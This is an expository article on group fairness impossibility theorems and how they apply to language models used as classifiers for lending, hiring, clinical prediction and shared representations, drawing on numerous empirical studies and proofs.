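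Some evidence suggests that predictions of life outcomes can improve. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model, trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people, that outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns that poor results in an earlier contest, which used the same survey as Cantrell and colleagues, do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The entries in the Dutch contest date from 2024 and included a fine-tuned language model that did slightly worse than the best decision-tree model, but today's language models are much more capable. Some outcomes will probably become more predictable, especially with richer records, but perfect prediction of what individuals will do seems very unlikely.

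The exception is more realistic when the outcome is already in the input. A capable model checking whether a job application mentions a degree could get almost every case right, and little of the conflict would remain. But a model that reads the application perfectly may still be poor at predicting whether the applicant will succeed in the job.

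## A language model used as a classifier for one task

A lender might give a language model a description of each applicant and ask whether the applicant will repay a loan. The setting of use is then fixed, so the model has error rates in the same sense that COMPAS does. This is the simplest case in which the theorems of 2016 and 2017 apply to a general-purpose model.

### From text to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used these probabilities to obtain risk scores from 17 models. They turned people's answers to the American Community Survey into short sentences and added a multiple-choice question about whether the person earned more than $50,000. If a model gives the answer "above" a probability of 0.36 and "below"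 a probability of 0.24, the score is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6. Models tend to favour answers in certain positions, so Cruz and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the results.

A second method is to ask the model to state a probability as a number. A third is to ask for a yes or no, which produces a decision but no score. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, point out that users who cannot see token probabilities can ask the same question several times and use the share of "yes" answers as a score.

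The theorems apply unchanged to all three methods, whatever else the model can do, because each method produces either a score or a yes-or-no decision for every person. Matsui Smola and Smola cover both cases with one proof about averages. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the average decision among people with a negative outcome is the false positive rate, and the average decision among people with a positive outcome is 1 minus the false negative rate.

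The theorems rule out meeting certain criteria together, but a language model might not meet any of them. Checking whether it does requires data on real outcomes.

### Calibration by group

Cruz and colleagues tested the models on data from about 160,000 people in the 2018 survey. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of positives across ten ranges of scores. They also measured AUC, which reflects how well the scores rank people. The table shows four models tuned to follow instructions and XGBoost, a conventional method that they trained on data from 1.5 million people.

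| Model | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, stated number | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

The language models ranked people fairly well, but their scores were poor estimates of probability. With multiple-choice questions, instruction-tuned models often gave scores close to 0 or 1 even when the outcome was very uncertain. Asking for a number instead usually improved the scores.

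Two of the models were also miscalibrated by race. Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income, and for Yi 34B the difference was 0.13. With a single cutoff, Black people would need a higher chance of a high income than Asian people to be classified as high earners. The other models had smaller differences, and some models without instruction tuning overestimated Black people's incomes relative to other groups.

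Calibration is achievable on its own, so the theorems do not explain these gaps. A user with outcome data could correct the scores for each group, but the corrected scores would generally violate the balance conditions.

These models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. There is little evidence on how well newer models are calibrated for each group. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes Lang1, a family of language models fine-tuned for hospital tasks. The Lang1 models were well calibrated overall on five tasks, and their performance at predicting readmission varied moderately between groups of patients.

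### Error rates by group

Medicine has some of the clearest evidence on error rates, because hospitals record what happens to their patients. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, used Qwen3-32B to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. They tested it on 13,546 patients, of whom 14.5% died. The table shows the false negative rate, the share of deaths the model failed to predict. The last column shows the effect of a fairness instruction, discussed below.

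| Group | Plain prompt | With a fairness instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 19.1% |
| Aged 60 or over | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| White | 25.1% | 30.9% |
| Black | 19.3% | 23.5% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 27.8% |
| Other race | 33.6% | 33.2% |

With the plain prompt, the model missed deaths among older patients more than twice as often as among younger ones. It also missed deaths more often among men than women, and among white patients than Black patients. The figures for Asian patients are unreliable because the test set included only 154 of them. If they died at the average rate, there were about 22 deaths, so one more missed death would raise the false negative rate by 4 or 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues compared only false negative rates, but error-rate balance also requires equal false positive rates.

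*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with conventional decision-tree models at predicting transfer to intensive care and discharge from hospital within 24 hours. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was fairer than the conventional models in all 12 comparisons, which covered equalized odds and demographic parity by race, sex and age on both tasks. But its AUC was only 0.60 for intensive care and 0.63 for discharge, compared with 0.89 and 0.85 for the conventional models.

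Brown and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been fairer because it had not learned the biases in local data. Its weak predictions could also explain the result, since even a tool that flags patients at random has equal error rates in every group. *ClinicRealm* similarly reports that language models without task-specific training generally came closer to equal true positive rates than conventional models did. Fine-tuning sometimes widened the gaps, which the study attributes to misleading correlations in the training data. Some widening would be expected anyway if fine-tuning made the scores more informative and better calibrated.

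Zhang and Chu (2026) report an extreme case in *Same Model, Different People*. They used Qwen3-4B to predict whether Californians had a job, with a threshold of 0.5. The model ranked people well (AUC 0.82) but classified only 0.094% of them as employed, when the true figure was 45%. Because it made so few positive predictions, its error rates for men and women could differ by less than a percentage point. The model would easily pass a test of equal error rates even though it was useless at that threshold.

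Good outcome data are harder to find in lending. Zhang and Chu also tested models on mortgage applications, but the recorded outcome was whether the lender had approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. Equal error rates on such data show only that a model reproduces past decisions equally well for each group. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested models on loan data from Germany, Ghana and the United States. Llama 3 8B had no gap in true positive rates on the German data, but a baseline that appears to give every applicant the same answer also had none.

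Employers see the job performance only of the people they hire. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that studies of accuracy have relied on agreement with human ratings or past hiring decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found significant demographic biases in several language models that classified résumés. It also concluded that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair. The theorems allow this because they concern conflicts between fairness criteria, not between fairness and accuracy.

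### Audits that swap names

Most studies of language models in hiring instead give a model two applications that are identical except for the name and check whether its answer changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, uses 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates applying to 6,006 real job postings. In each pair, one candidate has a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

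The candidates do not exist, so none of them succeeds or fails in the job. Without those outcomes, there is no base rate, and nobody can calculate calibration or error rates. The audit tests whether the name has a causal effect on the answer.

A model that ignores names completely passes a name-swap audit, but its error rates will generally still differ between groups when one group has more high-risk members. Using names may make the model's scores better calibrated, but it will then fail the audit.

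Results from name-swap audits are mixed. According to the overview in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), several studies found racial or gender disparities in résumé screening, while one that changed names in Indian interview transcripts found no significant effect. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in how often Gemma-3-12B approved mortgages for applicants with typically Black and typically white names. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that demographic indicators had no significant average effect on a model's scores for freelancers, but that the model weighed traits such as experience and price differently for different groups.

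When a model compares two candidates directly, their order can matter more than their demographics. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) separated the two effects by presenting each pair in both orders. In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a preference of 0.11 for candidates from marginalised groups and 0.80 for whichever candidate came first. Across six models, the demographic preference ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, always in favour of marginalised groups, and the preference for the first candidate ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake the order effect for racial bias.

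*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested whether an AI assistant still assessed legal requirements correctly when defendants' names in 155 real court files were replaced with names typical of eight combinations of race and gender. Accuracy differed by at most 0.0076, which is good evidence that names had little effect on it. But because each file appeared under all eight kinds of name, the result does not show how accurate the assistant is for the real defendants in each group, whose cases may differ in other ways.

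### Wording, examples and number formats

Changing the prompt creates a new predictor, so measurements made with one prompt may not hold for another. The calibration error of GPT-4o mini, for example, fell from 0.24 to 0.05 when Cruz and colleagues asked for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer. *Accept or Deny?* found that adding eight solved examples to the prompt could create significant gaps in true positive rates.

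Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, tested how the style of a question affects a model's accuracy. They had one language model rephrase questions about income as if people of different races and sexes had written them, and a second model answer them. Accuracy was 60% for the supposed style of Black women, 70% for white women and white men, and 75% for Black men. The groups are the people asking the questions, not the people whose income the model predicts. Because a model imitated the styles, they may reflect stereotypes more than how people in these groups write.

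The number format and software used to run a model can affect an audit. Zhang and Chu had Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, predict whether people were employed. Switching to the lower-precision FP8 format and different software raised the share of people it classified as employed from 45% to 54%. The gap in that share between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, and the equalized-odds gap fell from 5.2 to 3.9. The model therefore went from failing to passing an audit with a tolerance of 5 points.

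When Zhang and Chu compared the two versions with the same number of people selected, the FP8 version also failed demographic parity, so the earlier result does not show that FP8 made the model fairer. Smaller changes, which affected only the arithmetic, altered some decisions near the threshold but none of the audit results in the main tests. In practice, an audit result just inside the tolerance can easily change.

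### Asking the model to be fair

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood et al., 2024) tested the effect of adding an instruction to treat groups fairly to a prompt that asked Google's PaLM 2 S to identify toxic online comments. The "true" outcome here is a label for the comment, not something that later happened to a person. Without the fairness instruction, the false positive rate was 89% higher for comments about Muslims, and 48% higher for comments about Jews, than for comments about Christians.

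Atwood and colleagues tried three instructions, ranging from a general request to be as fair as possible to one that named the religious group. False positive rates were still about 40% higher for comments about Muslims and Jews than for comments about Christians. The gap for Muslims had shrunk substantially, but the instructions that narrowed it also made the classifier less accurate. Adjusting the scores after training worked better than the instructions did.

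Atwood and colleagues' explanation is that group fairness is a property of a population, while the model processes one comment at a time, without a record of how many comments about each group it has already flagged or how many of those flags were wrong. Parity is still possible when cases are handled one at a time. A conventional classifier also scores people separately, but its designer can use data on the whole population to choose the thresholds. Someone with the same data could try different prompts for the language model until the error rates matched, but Xian and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to improve a prompt except by trial and error.

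The intensive care results show that an instruction can narrow a gap without helping either group. Zhang and colleagues told the model not to base its predictions on age, sex or ethnicity. The gap in false negative rates between men and women fell from 8.3 to 7.0 points, but only because the model missed more deaths in both groups, with a larger increase for women. The gap between white and Black patients grew from 5.8 to 7.4 points, though a change that small could be due to chance.

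Zhang and colleagues report much better results from adding a similar past case that the model had got wrong, along with the correct answer. With this method, the false negative rate was 25.9% for men and 25.6% for women, but the paper also gives an overall rate of 15%. An overall rate cannot be lower than the rates for both sexes, so these figures cannot all describe the same predictions.

### Showing the model many cases at once

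If the difficulty is that the model sees only one case, it can be shown several at once. The current version of *Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called FABLE, which gives a model 12 people at a time with an instruction to satisfy a stated definition of fairness. To reduce the effect of order, FABLE shuffles each batch five times and takes a majority vote on each person.

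Chhikara and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on data about income, reoffending (from COMPAS) and law school admissions. They used four definitions of group fairness, including demographic parity and equalized odds. Adding a definition to the prompt raised the fairness score and lowered accuracy in all 72 comparisons with prompts that gave no definition. When the prompt contained no solved examples, average accuracy fell from 68% to about 58%.

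The fairness score is the share of batches in which the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by no more than 0.2. Each batch has six people from each group, so a batch passes if the numbers of positive predictions differ by at most one. Tossing a coin for each person would pass 61% of batches, or 81% under the printed formula, which counts gaps in only one direction. With a fairness definition and no examples, the models averaged 59%, up from about 51% without a definition. Adding the definition moved both their fairness and their accuracy closer to what coin tosses would produce. The rise in the score is therefore weak evidence that the models were reasoning about fairness, although it doesn't prove that they were guessing.

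The method also avoids the conflict between criteria instead of resolving it. Each batch contains three people with a positive outcome and three with a negative outcome from each group, so the base rates are equal. This is one of the theorems' exceptions, and a perfect predictor would then satisfy every definition. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such balanced test sets made language-model methods look 36% to 138% fairer than realistic test sets did. On realistic data, conventional methods for reducing bias were both fairer and more accurate.

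Showing the model a batch could still help with demographic parity, because the model can count its own positive predictions for each group. It cannot check its error rates this way, because it does not have the true outcomes. Chhikara and colleagues did not check error rates either, because they used the same score, based on positive predictions, for all four definitions. Another drawback of batches is that a person's result may depend on who else is in the batch.

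The models did much better, often scoring perfectly, when Chhikara and colleagues showed them two versions of the same person, differing only in race or sex, and asked for consistent treatment. But the models could see both versions and only had to give them the same answer, so this is little evidence of how they would treat two real applicants in separate prompts.

### Leaving out the sensitive attribute

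Another common proposal is to remove race and sex from the prompt. In a spreadsheet, this means deleting those columns, although other columns may still reveal a person's race or sex. A written application contains many more clues, such as a name, a women's college or church membership.

Language models can use these clues. When race or sex is missing, Xian and colleagues' method for adjusting scores prompts the model to infer it from the rest of the text, which they note is often easy with biographies and online comments. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested language models that infer race from names. Adding the models' answers to an established statistical method improved its predictions of race.

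A model may be able to infer someone's race without using it to predict something else, but deleting race from the input cannot guarantee that the model doesn't use it. Deletion can also make predictions worse. When Brown and colleagues removed all demographic information, the AUC of GPT-4 with solved examples fell from 0.61 to 0.53 for predicting transfer to intensive care, while the conventional model's stayed at 0.89. They could not rule out that other features were proxies for the missing information.

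The theorems would still apply to a model that could not infer the attribute, and calibration could become harder to achieve. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined a financial technology company's loans using data on actual defaults. The company's score, which did not come from a language model, ignored race and gender and led to inaccurate loan prices. A reconstructed score that included both was calibrated for every racial group and for men and women.

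## One model for many tasks and populations

Suppose an employer accepts every applicant who holds a particular certificate. Among the applicants for one job, 50% of group A and 50% of group B hold it, so the rule satisfies demographic parity. Among the applicants for the next job, 60% of group A and 20% of group B hold it, so the same rule produces acceptance rates 40 percentage points apart. The rule's designer could not have foreseen this gap without knowing who would apply.

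The theorems of 2016 and 2017 concern a single setting of use, so they do not cover one model used for many tasks and populations. Later theorems address reuse directly, and most of them are about representations, the features a model computes from its input. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues proposed that a data owner could convert people's records into fair features once and share them, so that any classifier built on those features would also be fair. If this worked, the developer of a general-purpose model could address fairness before anyone chose a task.

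### When the population changes

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that any rule that accepts some people and rejects others violates demographic parity in some population. Such a rule must accept somebody in one group and reject somebody in the other. In a population made up only of those two kinds of people, the rule accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, a gap of 100 percentage points. In the certificate example, this would be a job for which every applicant from group A holds the certificate and no applicant from group B does. Features can therefore guarantee demographic parity in every population only if they are the same for everyone, which makes them useless.

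Error-rate balance fails in a similar way. Lechner and colleagues consider classifiers that make both positive and negative predictions and are neither always right nor always wrong. They show that the unfairness of any such classifier is at least 0.5 in some population, on a measure that averages the gaps in the two error rates. For example, group A might contain only positives whom the classifier misses, and group B only positives whom it catches, so the false negative rates are 100% and zero. For some classifiers, the proof has to compare a group that has positives with a group that has none, and it counts the missing error rate as zero. Those cases are less convincing because the second group has no positives to compare.

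These populations are extreme, and the theorems do not show that large gaps are typical, only that no guarantee covers every population. A developer who knew roughly how much populations vary could still offer a limited guarantee. For example, if a rule satisfies demographic parity in one population, and at most 5% of each group is replaced in the next, the gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points. In the certificate example, much more than 5% of group B changes between jobs, because the share of its applicants holding the certificate fell by 30 points.

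Many earlier papers reported success at learning fair features, but Lechner and Ben-David (2022) explain in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* that these papers assumed, often without saying so, that the designer knew the population. A designer who knows the population can give the features the same distribution in both groups, so that every classifier built on them accepts both groups at the same rate. This equality, called demographic parity, does not depend on the outcome, so the method works for any number of tasks. The guarantee no longer holds when someone uses the features on a different population, such as next year's applicants to a university.

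One of Lechner and Ben-David's examples is less persuasive. The training data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. But demographic parity compares rates within each group, so a change in the groups' relative sizes does not by itself break the guarantee. The guarantee fails only if the branch's applicants have different features from people of the same group in the training data.

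Even in a known population, demographic parity limits accuracy when the groups' base rates differ. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, a classifier that accepts 40% of each group must be wrong about at least 10% of each. At any shared acceptance rate, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) gives lower bounds on the lost accuracy that hold for every method of learning features that enforce demographic parity. Reusing such features for several tasks limits accuracy in this way on each task where the base rates differ.

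### Two tasks in one population

Error-rate balance depends on the outcome, so knowing the population is not enough to guarantee it. Lechner and colleagues' main theorem concerns two different tasks in the same population, with unequal base rates in at least one of them. No representation can meet all of these conditions:

- Every classifier built on it has balanced error rates when judged by the outcomes of the first task.
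- Every classifier built on it has balanced error rates when judged by the outcomes of the second task.
- It allows perfect prediction in both tasks.

Suppose a college wants to predict which students would pass a maths course and which would pass a writing course. There are 100 students in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would pass both | 40 | 20 |
| Would pass maths only | 20 | 10 |
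| Would pass writing only | 10 | 30 |
| Would pass neither | 30 | 40 |
| Base rate for maths | 60% | 30% |
| Base rate for writing | 50% | 50% |

If the representation allows perfect prediction in both tasks, someone could build a classifier on it that predicts writing results perfectly, then use that classifier to choose students for the maths course. Among students who would pass maths, it would accept two-thirds in each group. Among those who would fail maths, it would accept 25% in group A (10 of 40) and 43% in group B (30 of 70), so its false positive rates for maths would be unequal.

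The proof generalises this example. Each task's perfect classifier must have balanced error rates when judged by the other task's outcomes. These requirements fix the ratios between the four kinds of student, so each kind must make up the same share of both groups. The two groups must therefore have the same base rate in each task.

The theorem needs one exception, which Lechner and colleagues do not state, for tasks whose labels are exact opposites. Suppose one task is to predict who will repay a loan and the other is to predict who will not. A representation that records only whether each person will repay supports four classifiers, which accept everyone, nobody, those who will repay or those who will not. In both tasks, every error rate is either 0% or 100% and is the same in both groups, whatever the base rates. The exception is trivial because the two tasks require the same information.

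### What "every classifier" includes

The theorem depends heavily on the words "every classifier". The college has no good reason to choose maths students with a classifier for writing. If it used the perfect maths classifier instead, it would make no errors in either group. Lechner and colleagues call the guarantee for every classifier adversarial fairness, because it is meant to protect people even from a malicious user who wants to discriminate. They also define two weaker guarantees:

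- **Accuracy-driven fairness** requires balanced error rates only for the classifiers with the lowest possible error. It covers users who want accurate predictions and do not think about fairness.
- **A fairness-enabling representation** allows at least one classifier whose error and unfairness are both below chosen limits. It is enough for users who are trying to be fair.

A representation that allows perfect prediction in both tasks provides both weaker guarantees, because perfect classifiers make no errors. The theorem therefore shows that a supplier of features cannot prevent misuse, but it does not show that honest users will be unfair. When prediction is imperfect, the most accurate classifier can have unequal error rates, but this can also happen with a single task.

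Adversarial fairness is so demanding that, for predictive parity, it fails even with one task when base rates differ between groups. Any representation allows a classifier that accepts everyone, and that classifier's PPV for each group is the group's base rate.

A supplier cannot avoid the problem by checking features one at a time either. Lechner and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, each present in half of each group. In group A, everyone has both features or neither, while in group B, everyone has exactly one. A person's group cannot be inferred from either feature alone, but it can be determined from the two together. A classifier that accepts people whose two features match would accept all of group A and none of group B.

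When users choose a classifier only for its accuracy, adding a feature can make error rates across groups more or less equal. If the most accurate classifier makes one false positive in each of two equally large groups, a new feature that corrects only one of those errors creates a gap. So nobody can judge whether a feature is fair without knowing which other features the classifier will use.

### Checklists of criteria

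Matsui Smola and Smola prove that an auditor cannot certify that two groups have the same distribution of features by testing more criteria, however long the finite list, if the features can take infinitely many values. Each criterion compares an average between the groups, such as average income or the share of people a classifier accepts. For example, two groups might have the same average age and income, but income might rise with age in only one of them.

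The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the vector extends in one direction, so a finite checklist can miss a difference that lies in a direction it doesn't cover. Anyone who knew the vector could use it to write a criterion that detects the difference, but a new pair of groups could satisfy that criterion as well as the others and still differ.

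This result holds even when base rates are equal, but it concerns equality rather than fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that no finite checklist can certify fairness, but this follows only if every difference between the groups' features counts as unfair. The difference in average height between men and women, for example, does not make a loan decision unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola accept in the appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the application. A short checklist can also certify narrower properties, such as error-rate balance for a yes-or-no decision, which takes only two comparisons to check.

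Matsui Smola and Smola tested on three datasets how much a checklist misses. They chose criteria that captured as much of the variation in the data as possible, without using the difference between the groups. The table shows how many criteria were needed to reduce the undetected share of the squared difference to 10%, which corresponds to about 32% of the difference itself. The last two rows concern the trade-off discussed below.

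| | Adult (US incomes) | COMPAS | Census survey (Californian incomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Men and women | Black and white | White and non-white |
| Gap in base rates | 19.9 points | 13.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Criteria needed to leave 10% | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| Highest TPR − FPR with balanced error rates | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Gap in selection rates this requires | 12.6 points | 4.0 points | 5.5 points |

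A single criterion designed for the two groups left only 0.6% to 4% of the squared difference, which was no more than noise. An auditor who knows what to test for can therefore learn more from one test than from a long generic list. In a separate test, Matsui Smola and Smola matched the groups exactly on the average of every feature, but a statistical test still distinguished the groups in all three datasets.

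### Features without group information

Matsui Smola and Smola also ask whether a designer can remove group information from the features and keep what is useful for prediction. They require the features to have the same distribution in the two groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. If base rates differ between the groups, such features contain no information about the outcome. The proof is the earlier argument that independence and separation conflict, applied to features instead of a score.

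This result covers one task and depends on requiring both conditions. Features that predict the outcome perfectly can satisfy the condition on people with the same outcome, and features with the same overall distribution in both groups can still be informative. A supplier whose users have many tasks cannot check the distributions among people with the same outcome before knowing what the outcome is. Matsui Smola and Smola leave open which features are best for a family of tasks.

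Approximate versions of the two conditions leave room for useful predictions. For yes-or-no decisions, the trade-off is:

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × |TPR − FPR|

The last factor measures how informative the decision is, and the inequality holds with either group's rates. If the base rates differ by 0.2 and the TPR exceeds the FPR by 0.5, the total unfairness must be at least 0.10. A designer can distribute this total in different ways. With base rates of 50% and 30%, here are two classifiers that reach the minimum:

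| | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | Selection rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced error rates | 70% and 70% | 20% and 20% | 45% and 35% |
| Demographic parity | 65% and 75% | 15% and 25% | 40% and 40% |

Actual tools can be far from the minimum. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS put 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants in the higher-risk category, a gap of 24 points, and the larger gap in error rates was 21 points. The two gaps add up to 0.45, while the minimum for an equally informative label is about 0.035. But to get close to the minimum, a tool would generally have to give up calibration and predictive parity, which the inequality leaves out.

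Matsui Smola and Smola give a method that reaches the minimum, up to the values of TPR − FPR in the earlier table, by using a separate randomised threshold for each group. The method requires data on outcomes and group membership from the setting where it is used. They also tested three established methods of learning fair features, most of which fell well short of the best possible trade-off.

### An approximate guarantee for unknown tasks

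*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) gives a more positive result for a data owner who shares features without knowing what users will predict. It proves that features can guarantee approximate fairness for the tasks they predict well.

The strength of the guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, α, is the distance between the two groups' distributions of features, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The second, β, measures how much the features of people with positive and negative outcomes overlap, from 0 if the features allow perfect prediction to 1 if they carry no information about the outcome. Shen and colleagues show that seven measures of unfairness, covering independence, separation and calibration, are each at most a constant times the larger of α and β. The constant depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups.

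Accuracy matters because groups can be equal overall but unequal among people with the same outcome. Suppose half of each group is positive, and a feature is present only in group A's positives and group B's negatives. Half of each group has the feature, so α is 0, but a classifier that accepts people with the feature accepts all of group A's positives and none of group B's. If the groups are the same size, the feature also doesn't help predict the outcome, so β is 1. This cannot happen when β is 0, because positives and negatives then have entirely different features. Groups that match overall must then also match among positives and among negatives.

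If base rates differ, α and β cannot both be 0. Perfect prediction, for example, requires α to be at least the gap in base rates. Shen and colleagues' guarantee is therefore consistent with the impossibility theorems. It is also consistent with Lechner and colleagues' result, because it assumes that the population stays the same and covers only tasks with a low enough β.

The guarantee can be very weak in practice. Shen and colleagues learned fair features from the Adult data without using incomes, with sex as the sensitive attribute, then trained a classifier on those features to predict income.

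| Gap between men and women | Ordinary features | Fair features | Guaranteed maximum, fair features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| True positive rate | 10 points | 4 points | 100 points |
| False positive rate | 11 points | 1 point | 53 points |

The actual gaps became much smaller, but the theorem would have allowed the largest possible gap in true positive rates. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 81% to 68%. The guarantee is also less certain than it looks, because Shen and colleagues estimated α from how well a neural network could infer sex from the features. A better predictor might find more information about sex, which would mean the true bounds are looser.

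The results were better on images of simple objects, where the sensitive attribute was the object's colour and was unrelated to the outcomes. The guaranteed maximum gaps in error rates were 11 to 34 points, and the actual gaps were about 1 point or less. But base rates did not differ between the groups, so the criteria did not conflict.

Courts used COMPAS even though its higher-risk label has a balanced accuracy of about 65% on ProPublica's counts, lower than the 68% in the Adult experiment. This suggests that people do use inaccurate predictions, contrary to Shen and colleagues' argument that leaving out badly predicted tasks matters little because people are unlikely to use such predictions. Many of the tasks where fairness matters most are hard to predict, so the guarantee is probably weakest for those tasks.

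### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) presents three theorems that each concern a single task, so they are not about reuse, although they sound more general. They compare a rule's average loss, such as its error rate, in one group with its average loss among everyone else.

One theorem assumes that even the best possible rule makes some errors in the group. Suppose no rule can get the group's error rate below 30%. If everyone else has the same error rate as the group, the overall rate must also be at least 30%, even if a rule could have reached 10% for everyone else. Equalizing error rates may therefore require worse predictions for some people without improving them for others. This trade-off does not make equal error rates impossible. The same reasoning gives another theorem for cases where even the best rule in a limited class of models makes some errors in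 the group.

The remaining theorem concerns learning from limited data when a perfect rule exists. Than divides everyone else's error rate by the group's, or by a chosen minimum, c, if the group's rate is below c. For every learning method, the expected ratio is at least 1/4 on some task. But a ratio of 1 means equal error rates, so a method that is equally accurate for both groups also satisfies this bound. The theorem therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion that learning from finite data makes disparity unavoidable.

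Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. The argument uses a lower bound on a learner's worst-case error that is proportional to c, which is part of the measure of fairness and has no effect on the learner's errors. The bound holds with c = 1 for every learner, including one that ignores fairness, so it seems to show only that no method can learn every possible task from limited data.

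Than suggests that the theorem about limited classes of models could explain bias in language models, if their architecture prevents them from serving some groups well. Equalizing loss across groups would then require a higher overall loss. The paper does not show that any language model has such a limit.

### Users who write their own prompts

The result about changing populations applies to any prompt that leads a language model to accept some people and reject others. A developer who tests a hiring prompt on one employer's applicants cannot guarantee demographic parity for the next employer's. The certificate rule has the same problem, so it is not specific to language models.

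Lechner and colleagues' theorem about two tasks applies most directly when users can access a model's internal features, for example because the developer has released its weights, since they can then train any classifier they like. People who only write prompts have fewer options, because prompts might not be able to express every rule and the model may refuse some requests. But the proof needs only two classifiers. If the model perfectly answers one prompt about maths and another about writing, a user can select maths students using the answers about writing. The developer may never learn how the user applied the answers. So no developer can guarantee error-rate balance for every use of such a model if base rates differ and neither label is the negation of the other.

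Near-perfect accuracy is realistic mainly for tasks whose answer is already in the text. A small number of mistakes would not make the guarantee hold, since they would change the error rates in the college example by only a few points.

The trade-off between selection rates, error rates and informativeness applies to every yes-or-no decision, however the user words the prompt. The theorem about checklists is less of an obstacle. It would matter to a developer who wanted to certify that texts from two groups have the same distribution, but a user checking one decision only needs to compare a few rates.

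Shen and colleagues' guarantee could apply to a language model, but it would probably be too weak to be useful. A model's features are likely to preserve the clues to sex and race in written applications. If someone could infer applicants' sex from the features with a balanced accuracy of 95%, α would be at least 0.9. The guarantee would then allow the selection rates of men and women to differ by 90 percentage points.

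## Many groups at once and adjustments made for each use

A developer who cannot guarantee fairness for every use could supply scores that are accurate for many groups and leave each user to adjust the decisions. This is the most promising way to reuse one model, but it requires data that many users of a language model do not have.

### Balanced by race and by sex, but not by both

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else, in a population where the four combinations of race and sex are equally common.

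| Share accepted | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for either attribute alone, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. If the true outcome is unrelated to race and sex, the table also gives the false positive rates, so an audit that checked race and sex separately would find those equal too. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally.

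An auditor could test the combinations as well, but there are soon too many for the available data. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people has fewer than ten people per combination on average, and only those with a negative outcome count towards the false positive rate. Kearns and colleagues do not see this as a large obstacle, because the data needed to estimate one population-wide average for every combination, such as the share of all people who are in the combination and accepted, grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. However, estimating the acceptance rate within a combination that makes up one person in a thousand takes about a thousand times as much data as estimating a population-wide average to the same precision.

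Finding the worst-treated group is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary learning methods can still work in practice, and they used these methods to train classifiers on data about crime in American communities. The classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across groups based on 18 protected attributes.

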